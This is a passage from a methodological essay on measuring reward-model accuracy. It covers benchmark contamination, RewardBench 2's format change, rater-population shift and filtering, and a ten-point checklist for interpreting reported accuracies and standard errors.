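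Skywork removed the overlapping comparisons and retrained its models, and their scores rose by about half a point. Contamination could still have raised the original scores, because half a point is about 15 of the 3,000 prompts, and retraining alone can change a score by that much. The removed comparisons may also have been worse than the rest, so that removing them raised scores by more than losing the test prompts lowered them. A cleaner experiment would remove an equal number of similar comparisons that don't overlap with the benchmark, retrain several times, and compare the results.

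*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old prompts with new ones written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It is tempting to read the drop as the effect of unfamiliar prompts, but the task changed at the same time. The new benchmark mostly asks a reward model to pick the best of four responses, where guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. Suppose a model ranks the best response above any one alternative with a probability of 0.90. If the three results were independent, it would rank the best response above all three with a probability of

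0.90³ = 0.73.

The change of format alone could therefore lower a score by 17 points, although the drop would be smaller in practice because the three results are correlated. The new benchmark also has harder subjects, which could also lower scores. To isolate the effect of new prompts, an analyst would have to test the same models on old and new prompts of similar difficulty, with the same number of responses per prompt. Neither benchmark identifies individual raters, so neither can measure error on new raters.

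Contamination is harder to check when the training data are secret. Ryan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge without any information about the user, was right 68.1 per cent of the time on Chatbot Arena and 56.5 per cent on PRISM. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 59.9 and 56.1 per cent. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data. Gemini's larger lead on Chatbot Arena fits that explanation, but Gemini might instead be better at the kind of question people ask there.

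### Raters from a different population

Held-out raters come from the same population as the training raters, and filtering can narrow that population. Ryan et al. started with 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and kept 131, or 1 per cent, partly because they required at least five comparisons per person. The PRISM tests by Bose et al. and Cai et al. leave out participants with fewer than six conversations. These results therefore describe frequent users. Someone who tries a chatbot once may have different tastes, and an adaptive model would have no examples from that person.

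Analysts sometimes weight raters by age, sex or country to adjust for a change of population. This works only if those characteristics predict the relevant differences. Raj compared the fitted lines of PRISM participants by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance. Weighting by these characteristics would therefore do little to correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. The result doesn't show whether demographic groups prefer different responses.

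*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for testing language understanding. Models did better when they were given an identifier for the annotator, and often did worse on examples from annotators who were absent from training. The paper recommends using different annotators for the training and test sets.

However, its annotators wrote the examples, so the models' inputs reflected the annotators' wording habits. Most preference raters only choose between responses that language models wrote, which gives a pooled reward model less information about the raters. PRISM is an intermediate case because its participants wrote the prompts but not the responses.

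MultiPref would allow a direct test of how well a reward model predicts a new population of raters, since both experts and crowdworkers judged every pair of responses. An analyst could train the model on crowdworkers' choices for some prompts, then test it on both groups' choices for other prompts. A difference in accuracy between the groups couldn't come from the prompts, which would be the same for both. It could reflect different preferences, but also different levels of agreement within each group, because a model can reach higher accuracy on raters who agree more with one another.

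### No comparison of all four splits

None of these studies measures all four errors on one real preference dataset, though Pahikkala and colleagues measured all four for drugs and their targets. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues compare known raters with new ones but don't separately compare known prompts with new ones. PRISM can't be used to get the missing results, because it is nested and so has almost no comparisons by new raters on known prompts.

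The Reddit results may mix two of the four cases, new raters on known prompts and new raters on new prompts. Bose and colleagues describe a new rater's test comparisons as absent from that rater's own examples, but the training raters may have judged some of the same posts. The single-fit method described earlier could measure all four errors on MultiPref, with a four-part split for adaptive models.

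### A checklist for a reported accuracy

1. Check whether any of the test raters' comparisons were in the training data. If so, the result is for known raters, even if the model is pooled.
2. For an adaptive model, find out how many examples each new rater supplied first, and whether they came from the same conversations as the test comparisons.
3. Look for overlap between test prompts and all earlier training data, including the data behind any ready-made reward model on which the new one is built.
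4. Find out which raters, prompts and close decisions the researchers removed. The accuracy applies only to what is left.
5. If the raters are simulated, count the distinct sources of their preferences rather than the number of simulated people.
6. Divide the width of a 95 per cent interval by 3.92 to get the standard error, and compare it with √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of comparisons. If the two are equal, the interval probably ignores the raters.
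7. Divide 7.7 points, the running example's standard deviation between raters, by the square root of the number of test raters. This gives 1.7 points for 20 raters and 0.5 for 278. If the raters vary that much, the standard error can't be smaller, however many comparisons there are.
8. If the reported uncertainty is a standard deviation over random halves of one group of raters, multiply it by about 1.4 to apply it to new raters. Don't divide it by the square root of the number of splits.
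9. When the claim is that one model beats another, look for the standard error of the paired difference, clustered by rater and, in crossed data, by prompt as well.
10. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would achieve and with the ceiling set by disagreement. An accuracy of 65 per cent is poor if raters nearly always agree, and may be close to the maximum if they rarely do.
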